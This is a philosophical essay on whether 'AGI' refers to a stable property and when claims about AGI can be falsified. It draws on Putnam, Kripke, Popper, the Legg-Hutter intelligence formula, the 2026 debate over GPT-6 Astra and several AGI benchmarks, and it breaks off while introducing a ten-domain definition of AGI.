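# Whether "AGI" has a stable meaning, and when claims about AGI and AI safety can be shown false

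## What it takes for a word to refer and for a claim to be falsifiable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI systems with abilities roughly as broad as a human being's. Companies and researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model might mark the arrival of AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Critics who spoke to Information Age for *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* rejected that conclusion but did not dispute the model's test scores. ARC Prize, which ran the most discussed of the tests, declined to call the model AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

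People who agree on the scores but not on the conclusion might differ over what else the model can do, or they might mean different things by "AGI". The word might also mean too little for either side to be right. Telling these cases apart takes some philosophy of language, on how words refer to things, and some philosophy of science, on what makes a claim falsifiable.

### Descriptions and samples

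A word refers when it stands for something, as "Paris" stands for a city and "gold" for a metal. On one account, a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. "Bachelor" is one of the clearest examples, because it refers to whoever fits the description "unmarried man". The account is attractive because it ties reference to something speakers know, so two people who disagree about a word can compare their descriptions.

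Saul Kripke attacked this account in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. Suppose all that someone believes about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, a famous theorem in logic. Suppose also that an obscure man named Schmidt really found the proof and Gödel stole the manuscript. On the description account, this person's word "Gödel" refers to Schmidt, because Schmidt fits the description. That seems wrong, because the person has a false belief about Gödel and has not been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke proposed instead that somebody first gives the man the name, and later speakers learn it from earlier ones and intend to use it for the same man. He argued similarly about substances. If we discovered that gold only looks yellow because of a trick of the light, we would not conclude that there is no gold.

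The best-known argument about substances is Hilary Putnam's. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid that people call "water" has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. XYZ fills the oceans and falls as rain, and nobody can tell it from water at normal temperatures and pressures. Visitors from Earth at first suppose that "water" means the same on both planets, but they correct themselves once they learn that the liquid is XYZ.

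*The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975) considers the two planets in 1750, before anyone on either knew the chemistry of what they called "water". An Earth speaker and his double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts about "water" and would describe it in the same words, yet the Earth speaker is talking about H2O and his double about XYZ. If that is right, the description in a speaker's head cannot settle the word's extension, the set of things the word is true of.

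On this second account, a sample determines what a word refers to. Someone points at a glass and says, "this is water". The word then applies to any liquid with the same underlying nature as the liquid in the glass, even if no one has discovered that nature yet. Putnam considers a possible world in which the glass holds XYZ instead of H2O. He prefers to say that water is H2O in every world and that people in the other world use the same sound for something else. The alternative is to say that "water" has a single meaning but stands for different liquids in different worlds.

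Pointing can fail, though. Putnam's speaker presupposes that the liquid in the glass is the same as most of what other people have been calling water. If the glass turns out to hold gin, he withdraws the explanation. Some words have also been used successfully for a long time even though their samples share no single underlying nature. Putnam's example is jade, a word jewellers use for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look and feel alike but differ in chemical composition. So wide use of a word, even by experts with samples in hand, does not guarantee that it refers to a single kind of thing.

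The sample account does explain how people can use words they could not define. An overview of Putnam's influence in the New Statesman (2025) gives the example of a shopper who cannot tell a chanterelle from a porcini but still refers to chanterelles when she asks for them, because other people can tell the difference. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. It cannot fully explain reference, because no expert in the 17th century could have told H2O from XYZ, yet Putnam holds that speakers of that time meant by "water" what we mean. On his view, the liquid itself must have fixed what their word referred to.

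According to a set of University of Washington lecture notes, the argument depends entirely on the intuition that XYZ is not water. A reader without that intuition could say that there are two kinds of water, much as there are two kinds of jade, and no experiment would prove her wrong. Most philosophers do share the intuition. The New Statesman quotes one of them, Sawyer, as saying "We're all externalists now", an externalist being someone who thinks that what we mean depends partly on the world outside our heads. But their agreement about water need not extend to every noun. "Bachelor" still refers to whoever fits a description, and bachelors have no hidden nature for science to discover.

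It matters whether a new technical word refers by description or by sample. If it refers by description, somebody has to write the description down, and any dispute is then about whether a given thing fits it. If it refers by sample, nobody needs a definition yet, but there must be samples with something in common for researchers to find.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and emptiness

A word can disappoint its users in several ways, and the remedies differ.

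An ambiguous word has more than one meaning. "Football", for example, means soccer in Manchester and American football in Dallas. Two people who argue about whether football players wear helmets may not disagree about any player, in which case the argument ends once each says which game they mean.

A vague word, such as "tall", has one meaning but no sharp boundary. A two-metre man is tall, and it seems absurd that making a tall man one millimetre shorter could ever make him not tall. Yet 500 such steps lead to a man of a metre and a half, who is not tall. Asking which meaning of "tall" is intended doesn't help, because there is only one. Someone can draw a line, as a fairground does when it sets a minimum height for a ride, but other lines would fit the ordinary meaning just as well. Philosophers call each permissible way of drawing the line a sharpening. Vagueness is less damaging than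 it may seem, because we can still judge clear cases, such as the two-metre man, without a sharpening.

A word is empty if it refers to nothing. "Tooth fairy" is an empty term, even though children can say a lot about the tooth fairy. A term can be empty even when it is described precisely. In the 19th century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed a planet, Vulcan, inside the orbit of Mercury and calculated where it should be, but the planet does not exist.

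The two accounts of reference explain these faults differently. On the description account, a word is ambiguous if speakers attach different descriptions to it, and empty if nothing fits the description. On the sample account, a word can cover two things even if everyone gives the same description, as "jade" does.

The term "AGI" could be called ambiguous, vague or empty. It seems ambiguous, like "football", because people define it differently. OpenAI's charter, as Business Standard quotes it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. An autonomous machine that did most paid work better than people, but needed vastly more practice than any person, would satisfy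 the charter and fail ARC Prize's definition. The charter's "most" also seems vague, like "tall", because it has no clear cutoff. Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term, grants in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, so "AGI" refers to nothing if "general" is read strictly. He reads it less strictly, adding that some systems can still be more general than others.

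### Popper's criterion

Even when a word has a clear meaning, a claim that uses it may be unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper used falsifiability to separate empirical science from everything else.

Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* begins with the problem of induction, the step from particular observations to a general law. However many white swans we have seen, we are not entitled to conclude that all swans are white. If scientists had to prove their laws from observations, they would have no laws, so Popper sets a weaker requirement. A system of statements is empirical if experience could refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this requirement because a dry day would show it to be false. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not, because it is true in any weather and so gives no information about what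 the weather will be. Popper writes of laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say".

The criterion rests on an asymmetry in the logic of general statements. Write S for "is a swan" and W for "is white". Then "all swans are white" becomes

∀x (Sx → Wx),

or: for anything at all, if it is a swan then it is white. Let *a* be a particular bird. The report "*a* is a swan and *a* is not white", Sa ∧ ¬Wa, contradicts the general statement outright. The general statement implies that *a* is white if it is a swan; *a* is a swan and is not white; so the general statement is false. One bird is enough. In the other direction a million white swans prove nothing, for the next one may be black.

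With "there is somewhere a black swan" the positions reverse. Write B for "is black":

∃x (Sx ∧ Bx),

or: there is at least one thing that is a swan and is black. A single black swan proves it. No list of white swans refutes it, however long the list, because nobody can look everywhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as another example. Failing to find a unicorn in one place leaves all the other places.

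An unfalsifiable claim can be true. A European who said in 1650 that a black swan existed somewhere would have been making an unfalsifiable claim, but a correct one. Dutch sailors came across black swans in Western Australia in 1697.

An unfalsifiable claim can also be meaningful. Some of Popper's contemporaries in Vienna, among them Moritz Schlick and Friedrich Waismann, held that a statement has meaning only if someone could verify it. Popper objected that this would make the laws of physics meaningless, since nobody can verify them. Many readers then thought he was proposing falsifiability as a better test of meaning, but he called this a myth. He wrote that his criterion draws a line "inside meaningful language, not around it". He also credited some untestable speculation, such as atomism, with helping science advance. Calling a claim unfalsifiable is therefore a complaint that its author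 has not risked being shown wrong. The claim may still be true and worth thinking about.

Adding detail to an existence claim can make it falsifiable. Anyone could refute "There is a black swan on this lake this morning" by searching the lake. No number of failed searches could have refuted the bare claim that an element with atomic number 72, now called hafnium, exists somewhere. But Niels Bohr's theory of the atom predicted several of the element's properties, so chemists knew what to look for. "Someone will eventually build AGI" is like the bare claim, because it gives no date or properties and no run of failures could refute it. Adding a date helps only if people can also tell, when the date comes, whether anyone has built AGI.

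That last condition is easy to miss in the swan example because everyone can recognise a swan. "This model is AGI" is a claim about one particular thing, like "this bird is a swan", and we can ordinarily check such claims by looking. Critics of Astra differ on whether this one can be checked. In Information Age, Toby Walsh expects people to find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do and the model cannot, which would count against the claim, while Rebecca Johnson finds no definition stable enough to judge it by.

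Someone can also save "all swans are white" from refutation by redefining "swan" to exclude the black birds in Australia. Popper conceded that it is always logically possible to avoid a refutation by changing a definition, adding an auxiliary assumption (a further assumption about the test or its conditions), or refusing to accept the observation. Analysing a sentence's form cannot prevent this. He therefore made falsifiability partly a matter of conduct, because people who use the empirical method undertake not to avoid refutation in these ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes him as saying that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". A speaker may still revise a definition afterwards, but she is then making a new claim, which needs its own support.

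Someone also has to decide whether an observation that contradicts a claim really happened. A bird that looks black might be covered in soot. Popper accepted that one apparent counterexample rarely settles a matter in practice, because observers make mistakes. Checking has to stop somewhere, and he thought it stops when researchers agree to accept a report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared this to a jury, which reaches a finding of fact by following rules and whose verdict a court can later quash. The comparison also shows why terms need to be defined beforehand, since a jury can work with imperfect witnesses but can do little if the law does not say what the offence is.

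### Where the word AGI came from

The term "artificial general intelligence" was coined twice, and nobody set a binding definition either time. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could serve in "essentially any phase" of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. This is a description in the sense of the first account of reference. It is fairly demanding, but it doesn't specify how many phases could be missing before "essentially any" became false.

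The phrase entered general use by a different route. By Goertzel's account, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 about approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and they needed a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm at first but then decided it was better than the alternatives. He learned of Gubrud's article only some years later.

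Goertzel chose the phrase for its sound and associations. The main alternative was "strong AI", which Ray Kurzweil favoured, but it implied that other AI was "weak", which seemed rude to people who had built, say, an excellent chess program. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "AGI" kept the familiar "AI" and recalled the *g* factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are meant to measure. Goertzel acknowledges the term's defects. He writes that "intelligence" is poorly defined, and that Legg had helped to collect more than 70 definitions of it.

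The editors needed a name for an ambition that many people shared, and such a name can be useful without being exact. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, a guide to the subject by the researcher Pei Wang, likewise treats AGI as the name of a research field and traces the idea to the psychologists' *g*. An inexact name is enough for a field because its members don't have to decide whether a particular machine is an AGI. In 2002 there was also no such machine to point to, so if the word was to get its meaning from samples, the only ones available were human beings.

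## The view that AGI names one real property

Some people who use the term "AGI" think it refers to a real property that nobody can define yet, much as "water" referred to H2O before anyone knew the chemistry. On this view the competing definitions are rough descriptions of the same thing, and they should converge as researchers learn more about it. Temperature is a good precedent, since people measured it for about two centuries before physicists could say what it was.

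### Thermometers before a theory of heat

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The earliest instruments, in the 17th century, showed only that one thing was hotter than another, and people trusted them because they mostly agreed with the sense of touch. People could then use the instruments to correct that sense. For example, if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer gives a single reading.

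A temperature scale with numbers needed fixed points. Boiling water was an imperfect one because its temperature varies with the air pressure and even the vessel. In 1777 a Royal Society committee under Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam, whose temperature was steadier than the water's.

Measuring temperature between the fixed points was harder. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at freezing and at boiling will disagree in between. The mercury thermometer is right if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, but nobody can check that without already knowing the temperature. In the 1840s the French experimenter Victor Regnault avoided this problem by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, as they must if the type is accurate. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures because different kinds of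 glass expand differently. Air thermometers passed, even when Regnault varied the density of the air, so he used air. He didn't need to know what heat was to make this choice. Chang calls the process epistemic iteration. Researchers use an inherited standard to build a better one, then use the better one to find errors in the old one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, made a similar argument about AGI in 2013. Several experts had refused to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and one of them, Pat Hayes, said he did not accept the notion as meaningful. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* replies that precise definitions usually come late in research. Mathematicians had no proper definition of "number" until the 20th century. Engineers have worked on self-driving cars since the 1930s without settling whether the term covers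 a car that follows a buried cable, or the 1995 Navlab car, which drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States.

These examples show that research can go on without a definition, so we can discuss AGI before we have one, but they don't show that the undefined word refers to one property. "Self-driving car", for example, seems to be a vague description that many different machines satisfy to some degree, and nobody expects to discover an underlying property that they all share.

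Scientists came to accept temperature as one real property because different instruments came to agree about it. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) offers four possible tests for AGI, in what seemed to be increasing order of difficulty: fooling half the judges in a 30-minute conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, earning a university degree, and being able to do economically important jobs. These tests may not agree about a given machine, since a program might be able to do all the coursework for a degree but not make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

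Even correlated scores on different tests might not show that an AI has general intelligence. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs, unconnected to each other. More hardware would improve all the programs at once, so the bundle's scores on different tests would rise and fall together, as human scores do. Yet it might be unable to solve a new kind of problem.

People have discarded tests for AGI before. MIRI recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. When such machines arrived, hardly anyone concluded that they had general intelligence. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, says the field used to redraw the boundary after every advance to keep machines on the far side of it. Someone who thinks AGI is a real property can reply that chess was a poor test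 of it, but they need a reason other than the fact that a machine had won. Legg and Hutter (2007) give one in *Universal Intelligence*, where they point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

Even if general intelligence is a quantity like temperature, the comparison doesn't settle which machines count as AGI, because "AGI" is more like "hot" than like "temperature". Physicists found out what temperature is without finding a temperature at which things start to be hot. Someone would still have to decide how much general intelligence makes a machine an AGI, unless there is a natural threshold, like a boiling point.

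### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, later proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence with Marcus Hutter. They collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into a single definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, puzzle or job can be described this way.

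Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent, understood as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
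- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular general-purpose computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter cannot weight all the environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, if an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, which comes from a simple rule, even though a certain fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)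 welcomes measuring performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

A toy case shows how the formula works. Suppose there are only two environments. In one, the agent faces two levers, one of which pays. The other is chess. Say that the shortest program for the levers is 2 bits long and the shortest for chess is 5 bits (real programs would be far longer), so that the weights are 1/4 and 1/32. There are also two agents. The learner tries both levers, sticks with the one that pays, and is bad at chess. The chess program is superb at chess and hopeless with levers. Let each agent earn 0.9 in the environment that suits it and 0.1 in the other. Then

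Υ(learner) = 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/32 × 0.1 ≈ 0.228

Υ(chess program) = 1/4 × 0.1 + 1/32 × 0.9 ≈ 0.053.

The learner scores much higher. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of what has worked before. This is the right result for a measure of *general* intelligence, and it's encouraging that it follows from the formula.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real machine, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. This is a weaker objection to the definition than it may seem. Legg and Hutter compare intelligence to randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern. No finite set of checks can establish that a sequence is random, but if we defined randomness as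 passing a particular set of checks, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that we should keep the definition and look for better tests. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, similarly defined temperature using an ideal heat engine that nobody can build, and physicists then worked out how closely real gas thermometers approach the ideal.

### The choice of reference machine

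Kelvin could define a temperature scale that did not depend on mercury, air or any other substance because of a theorem that all ideal engines working between the same two temperatures have the same efficiency, whatever they run on. Legg and Hutter's definition has no equivalent theorem. To define a single property in the same way, they would need to prove that the choice of reference machine makes no real difference.

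Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translating program, so changing the reference machine changes K by no more than the length of that program. For many purposes that limit is good enough. But the weights depend exponentially on K, so a translating program only 3 bits long can change a weight by a factor of 8.

In the toy case, that is enough to reverse the result. On a second reference machine, the rules of chess could be a built-in command while the levers have to be written out. Chess would then take 2 bits to specify and the levers 5. The chess program would score 0.228 and the learner 0.053, although neither agent has changed. Real translators would be much longer than 3 bits, so the possible distortion is much greater.

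Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change rankings, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter show how large the effect can be. They consider an environment in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, or to "hell", where it is always 0. They then construct a weighting that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Under this weighting, any agent that starts with the action that leads to heaven scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts with the other action scores below 0.001, regardless of how else the agents differ.

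Using such tricks, they prove that AIXI, an idealised agent that gets the highest possible Υ on its own reference machine, can score as close to the minimum as you like on another. They also prove that every agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores very close to the maximum on some reference machine, and they call the measure "entirely subjective".

For any two agents that would at some point act differently, some reference machines rank one higher and some rank the other higher. Leike and Hutter show how to build an environment that, from that point on, always rewards one agent and never the other. A reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight will rank the rewarded agent higher, and either agent can be the rewarded one.

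The obvious defence is to exclude these machines as rigged, since no ordinary computer is built to punish agents for a wrong action, but attempts to find a natural machine have so far failed. Leike and Hutter agree that the rigged machines are unnatural, and they hope that somebody will find a natural one. One idea is to admit only machines that can imitate an ordinary computer with a short translator. But this would admit a rigged machine that Leike and Hutter describe, on which AIXI follows an arbitrary rule unless it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward from doing so. By their calculation, this machine needs a translator of at most 10 bits. Someone would also have to decide which computer is the ordinary one.

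The formula therefore defines a family of exact measures, one for each reference machine, rather than a single property. The measures that people would find reasonable probably all rank a flexible learner above a chess program. This is some evidence that comparisons of general intelligence are meaningful, but few people doubted that. Disputed cases are closer, so the choice of reference machine could change which system ranks higher. None of the measures specifies what score would make something an AGI.

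### A cluster of abilities

General intelligence may be a cluster of features, none of them strictly necessary, rather than a single quantity. Many useful words refer to clusters like this. Birds typically fly, for example, but penguins are birds that can't. If general intelligence is similar, we could recognise it without a formula.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment piece in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. The four are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist.

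1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. Humans have general intelligence.
3. We credit other people with it because of how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
4. Today's language models behave at least as impressively as many people whom we credit with general intelligence.
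5. The things that language models lack are not necessary for general intelligence.
6. So, by reasonable standards, some machines have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues support the fourth premise by sorting the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in a summary for the University of California. The lowest tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle tier covers gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They think the best models have reached the lower two tiers, and that it would be unfair to insist on the highest because very few humans reach it. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think we can still recognise clear cases, such as a human being on one side and a pocket calculator on the other.

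Most of the controversy is about the fifth premise. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes several of Chen and colleagues' replies to objections. They argue that models can be intelligent even though they assert falsehoods with confidence, since people also have false memories and biases. Needing far more data than a child doesn't rule out intelligence either, in their view, because a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as an equally strong player who took one. Models also don't have to set their own goals, since an oracle that answered every question correctly and otherwise kept silent would be intelligent without doing so. Nor do they need bodies, since we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent.

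Some of these answers are better than others. In a comment on the Daily Nous post, Daniel Story points out that the answer about bodies shifts away from the opening definition, which is about the cognitive tasks that humans can do. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body, so the radio alien may well be intelligent, but it would not have *general* intelligence as Chen and colleagues define it. Another commenter, Will Conner, finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. He would therefore deny that the oracle has general intelligence, so the example does not answer his objection.

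People who agree that general intelligence is real disagree about whether efficiency is part of it. ARC Prize includes efficient learning in its definition of AGI, and MIRI likewise divides what an agent can achieve by the resources it uses. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, says a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet. Legg and Hutter leave computing power out, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. But their formula does penalise slow learning, because an agent earns less reward while it is finding out what to do. Anyone who considers efficiency essential can accept every test score that Chen and colleagues cite and still reject their conclusion.

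Arguing feature by feature also has a general weakness. For each feature that models lack, Chen and colleagues can point to a person, or an imaginable being, that lacks it and is still intelligent. This shows that no single feature is necessary, but not that something could lack all of them at once and still be intelligent. A bird may be flightless, lose its feathers, or never lay an egg, but an animal that never had wings or feathers and came from a species that laid no eggs would not be a bird.

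### Behaviour and what lies behind it

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who also commented on the Daily Nous post, challenges the third premise with an old objection to the Turing test. A look-up table that stored an answer to everything anyone could type would behave exactly as an intelligent person does at a keyboard, but it would not be intelligent. Maudlin accepts that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, but he adds that we also know they are human and probably produce that behaviour in much the way we do. We know that a language model does not, and he thinks it is proper reasoning rather than bias to take that into account.

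Legg and Hutter had met the same objection in 2007 and replied that they did not care. They wanted to define capability, and a look-up table that succeeded in a huge range of environments would be astonishingly capable. The philosopher Edward Feser, who wrote *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* for Catholic World Report, would say that this confuses what intelligence is with how we detect it. *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, published by Tech Policy Press, instead describes intelligence as an inner state that lets a being doubt and weigh evidence. Nature also published a letter in reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*.

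The case for calling current models generally intelligent depends on which of Putnam's two accounts of reference applies. If "general intelligence" works like "water", with human beings as the samples, then a machine has it only if it shares whatever underlying nature produces intelligent behaviour in us. Good behaviour is some evidence of that, but Putnam's XYZ also looked and tasted like water. Nobody yet knows enough about brains to say what the underlying nature is, so on this reading Chen and colleagues' claim is premature. If the phrase instead works like "bachelor", and applies to whatever fits a description, then the look-up table is not a problem for their argument, and the case for current models is much stronger. But the argument then depends on the description, and other people attach different descriptions to the same words.

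Chen and colleagues take humans as their clear case, which suggests the first reading, but then argue from behaviour alone, which requires the second. At most, their argument establishes that some current systems fit one reasonable description of general intelligence. That is a substantial claim that would have astonished most people in 2013, but it does not show that ARC Prize or Maudlin has misunderstood what the term refers to. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the terms were interchangeable, and concludes that the answer to their question is yes in one sense and no in another.

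### Whether language is a threshold

The cluster view needs to explain why the abilities occur together. For birds, biologists can point to the shared evolutionary history of flight, feathers and hollow bones, which makes finding some of these traits good evidence that the others are present. A similar explanation for machines would make general intelligence more than an arbitrary list of abilities.

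Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford suggested an explanation in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema in 2023. They compared the language models of that year to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it to do many kinds of calculation, unlike earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer. Later computers improved on everything except this generality, which ENIAC already had. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think language models crossed a similar line when they began to do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

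Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser why language might matter so much. Predicting the next word of any text requires a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters this one task acquires a much broader capacity. He calls language "AGI-complete". If he is right, general intelligence does have a threshold, and machines have passed it.

The comparison with ENIAC is attractive because generality has an exact meaning in computing. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that a single machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, given the right instructions. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter at Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have extended the idea to intelligence. A universal machine usually runs another machine's program more slowly than the original does, and a slower response may be a less intelligent one. No one has proved a comparable theorem about language.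 Agüera y Arcas is right that there is no fixed limit to the things one can ask a language model to do, but the models of 2023 did many of them badly, whereas ENIAC got its sums right, given time.

He would not regard this as an objection, because he treats breadth and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The distinction is sensible, but it weakens the idea that "AGI" names one property. If the term means breadth alone, AGI arrived several years ago, as Agüera y Arcas says. Chen and colleagues require breadth at roughly human level, and they rely on expert performance that the early models could not have managed. Human level would also be an odd place for a natural boundary, and even Goertzel told Musser that it is "an arbitrary point".

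## The view that AGI is whatever a stated test measures

If human level is an arbitrary point, people could agree on a point and write a test for it without having to discover what general intelligence is. "AGI" would then mean "whatever passes the test", and everyone who saw the result would reach the same verdict.

Philosophers call this approach operationalism. The American physicist Percy Bridgman set it out in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), partly because of a problem in his laboratory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge broke down. He could not say how high the pressure was until he devised a new way to measure it. He came to think that a concept means no more than the procedure for applying it, or in his words, "the concept is synonymous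 with the corresponding set of operations".

Einstein's theory of relativity also impressed Bridgman. Physicists had long assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, but nobody had specified how to check. Einstein proposed sending a flash of light from each event to the midpoint between them and seeing whether the flashes arrive together. Bridgman thought physicists would not have needed Einstein's revolution if they had asked for such a procedure from the start.

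Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks for a similar procedure. OpenAI has sometimes described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age, Johnson asks which humans this means, what the system has to be smarter at, and what tools and memory it may use. Anyone designing a test has to answer these questions before running it. A test also lets people agree on a result without agreeing about intelligence. Maudlin thinks that what goes on inside a machine matters, and Chen and colleagues think that behaviour is enough, but they could still agree on what a system scored.

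Bridgman accepted the awkward conclusion that the length of a table and the distance to the moon are, strictly speaking, different concepts, because we measure the first with a ruler and the second by timing a beam of light. He allowed scientists to call both "length" if the two procedures give the same numbers wherever both can be used, as they do for a football pitch. Most proposed definitions of AGI come with different procedures, so Bridgman would want to know whether their results agree.

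### Paid work and percentiles

Under OpenAI's charter, a system is AGI if it is highly autonomous and does most economically valuable work better than people do. Testing this requires a way to add up different kinds of work. In a hypothetical economy of 30 programmers who earn $200,000 each and 70 carers who earn $40,000 each, a machine that outperforms only the programmers would be better than humans at 30% of the jobs, but those jobs would pay 68% of the wages. The machine would be AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to jobs. If carers' pay then rose to $100,000, the programmers' share of wages would fall to 46%, and the unchanged machine would no longer be AGI by either count.

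Johnson objects to the charter on similar grounds. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, so she thinks the definition contains a value judgement. The reference group is also unclear, since a machine could outperform the average person at drafting a contract and still be worse than any competent lawyer.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares a system with a more definite group, adults who have the skill in question. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that a system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of these adults, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. A second scale separates narrow systems from general ones. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a Virtuoso narrow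 system, while a Competent AGI would have to reach the 50th percentile across most tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the best chatbots of the time one level lower, as "Emerging AGI". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their grid, which marks Competent AGI as "not yet achieved".

DeepMind's scheme treats autonomy separately, so a system that only responded to requests could be a Competent AGI. It would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomy, however good its work was.

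Morris and colleagues did not supply the list of tasks, so the percentiles are less exact than they look. Someone could help a favoured system meet the "most tasks" standard by including many tasks it does well, and "most economically valuable work" has the same problem. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise the grid for having only two columns for breadth, narrow and general. They propose five degrees of generality instead. DeepMind has since published a cognitive framework that compares systems with people on separate abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and so gives a profile instead of a single level.

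### Ten cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed version of such a profile. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To specify those abilities, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of results on human ability tests. They looked for tests on which the same people tend to do well, and inferred that those tests draw on a common ability. The theory includes physical and sensory abilities, such as touch. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out six of these, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, and defines ten domains from the theory's remaining abilities.

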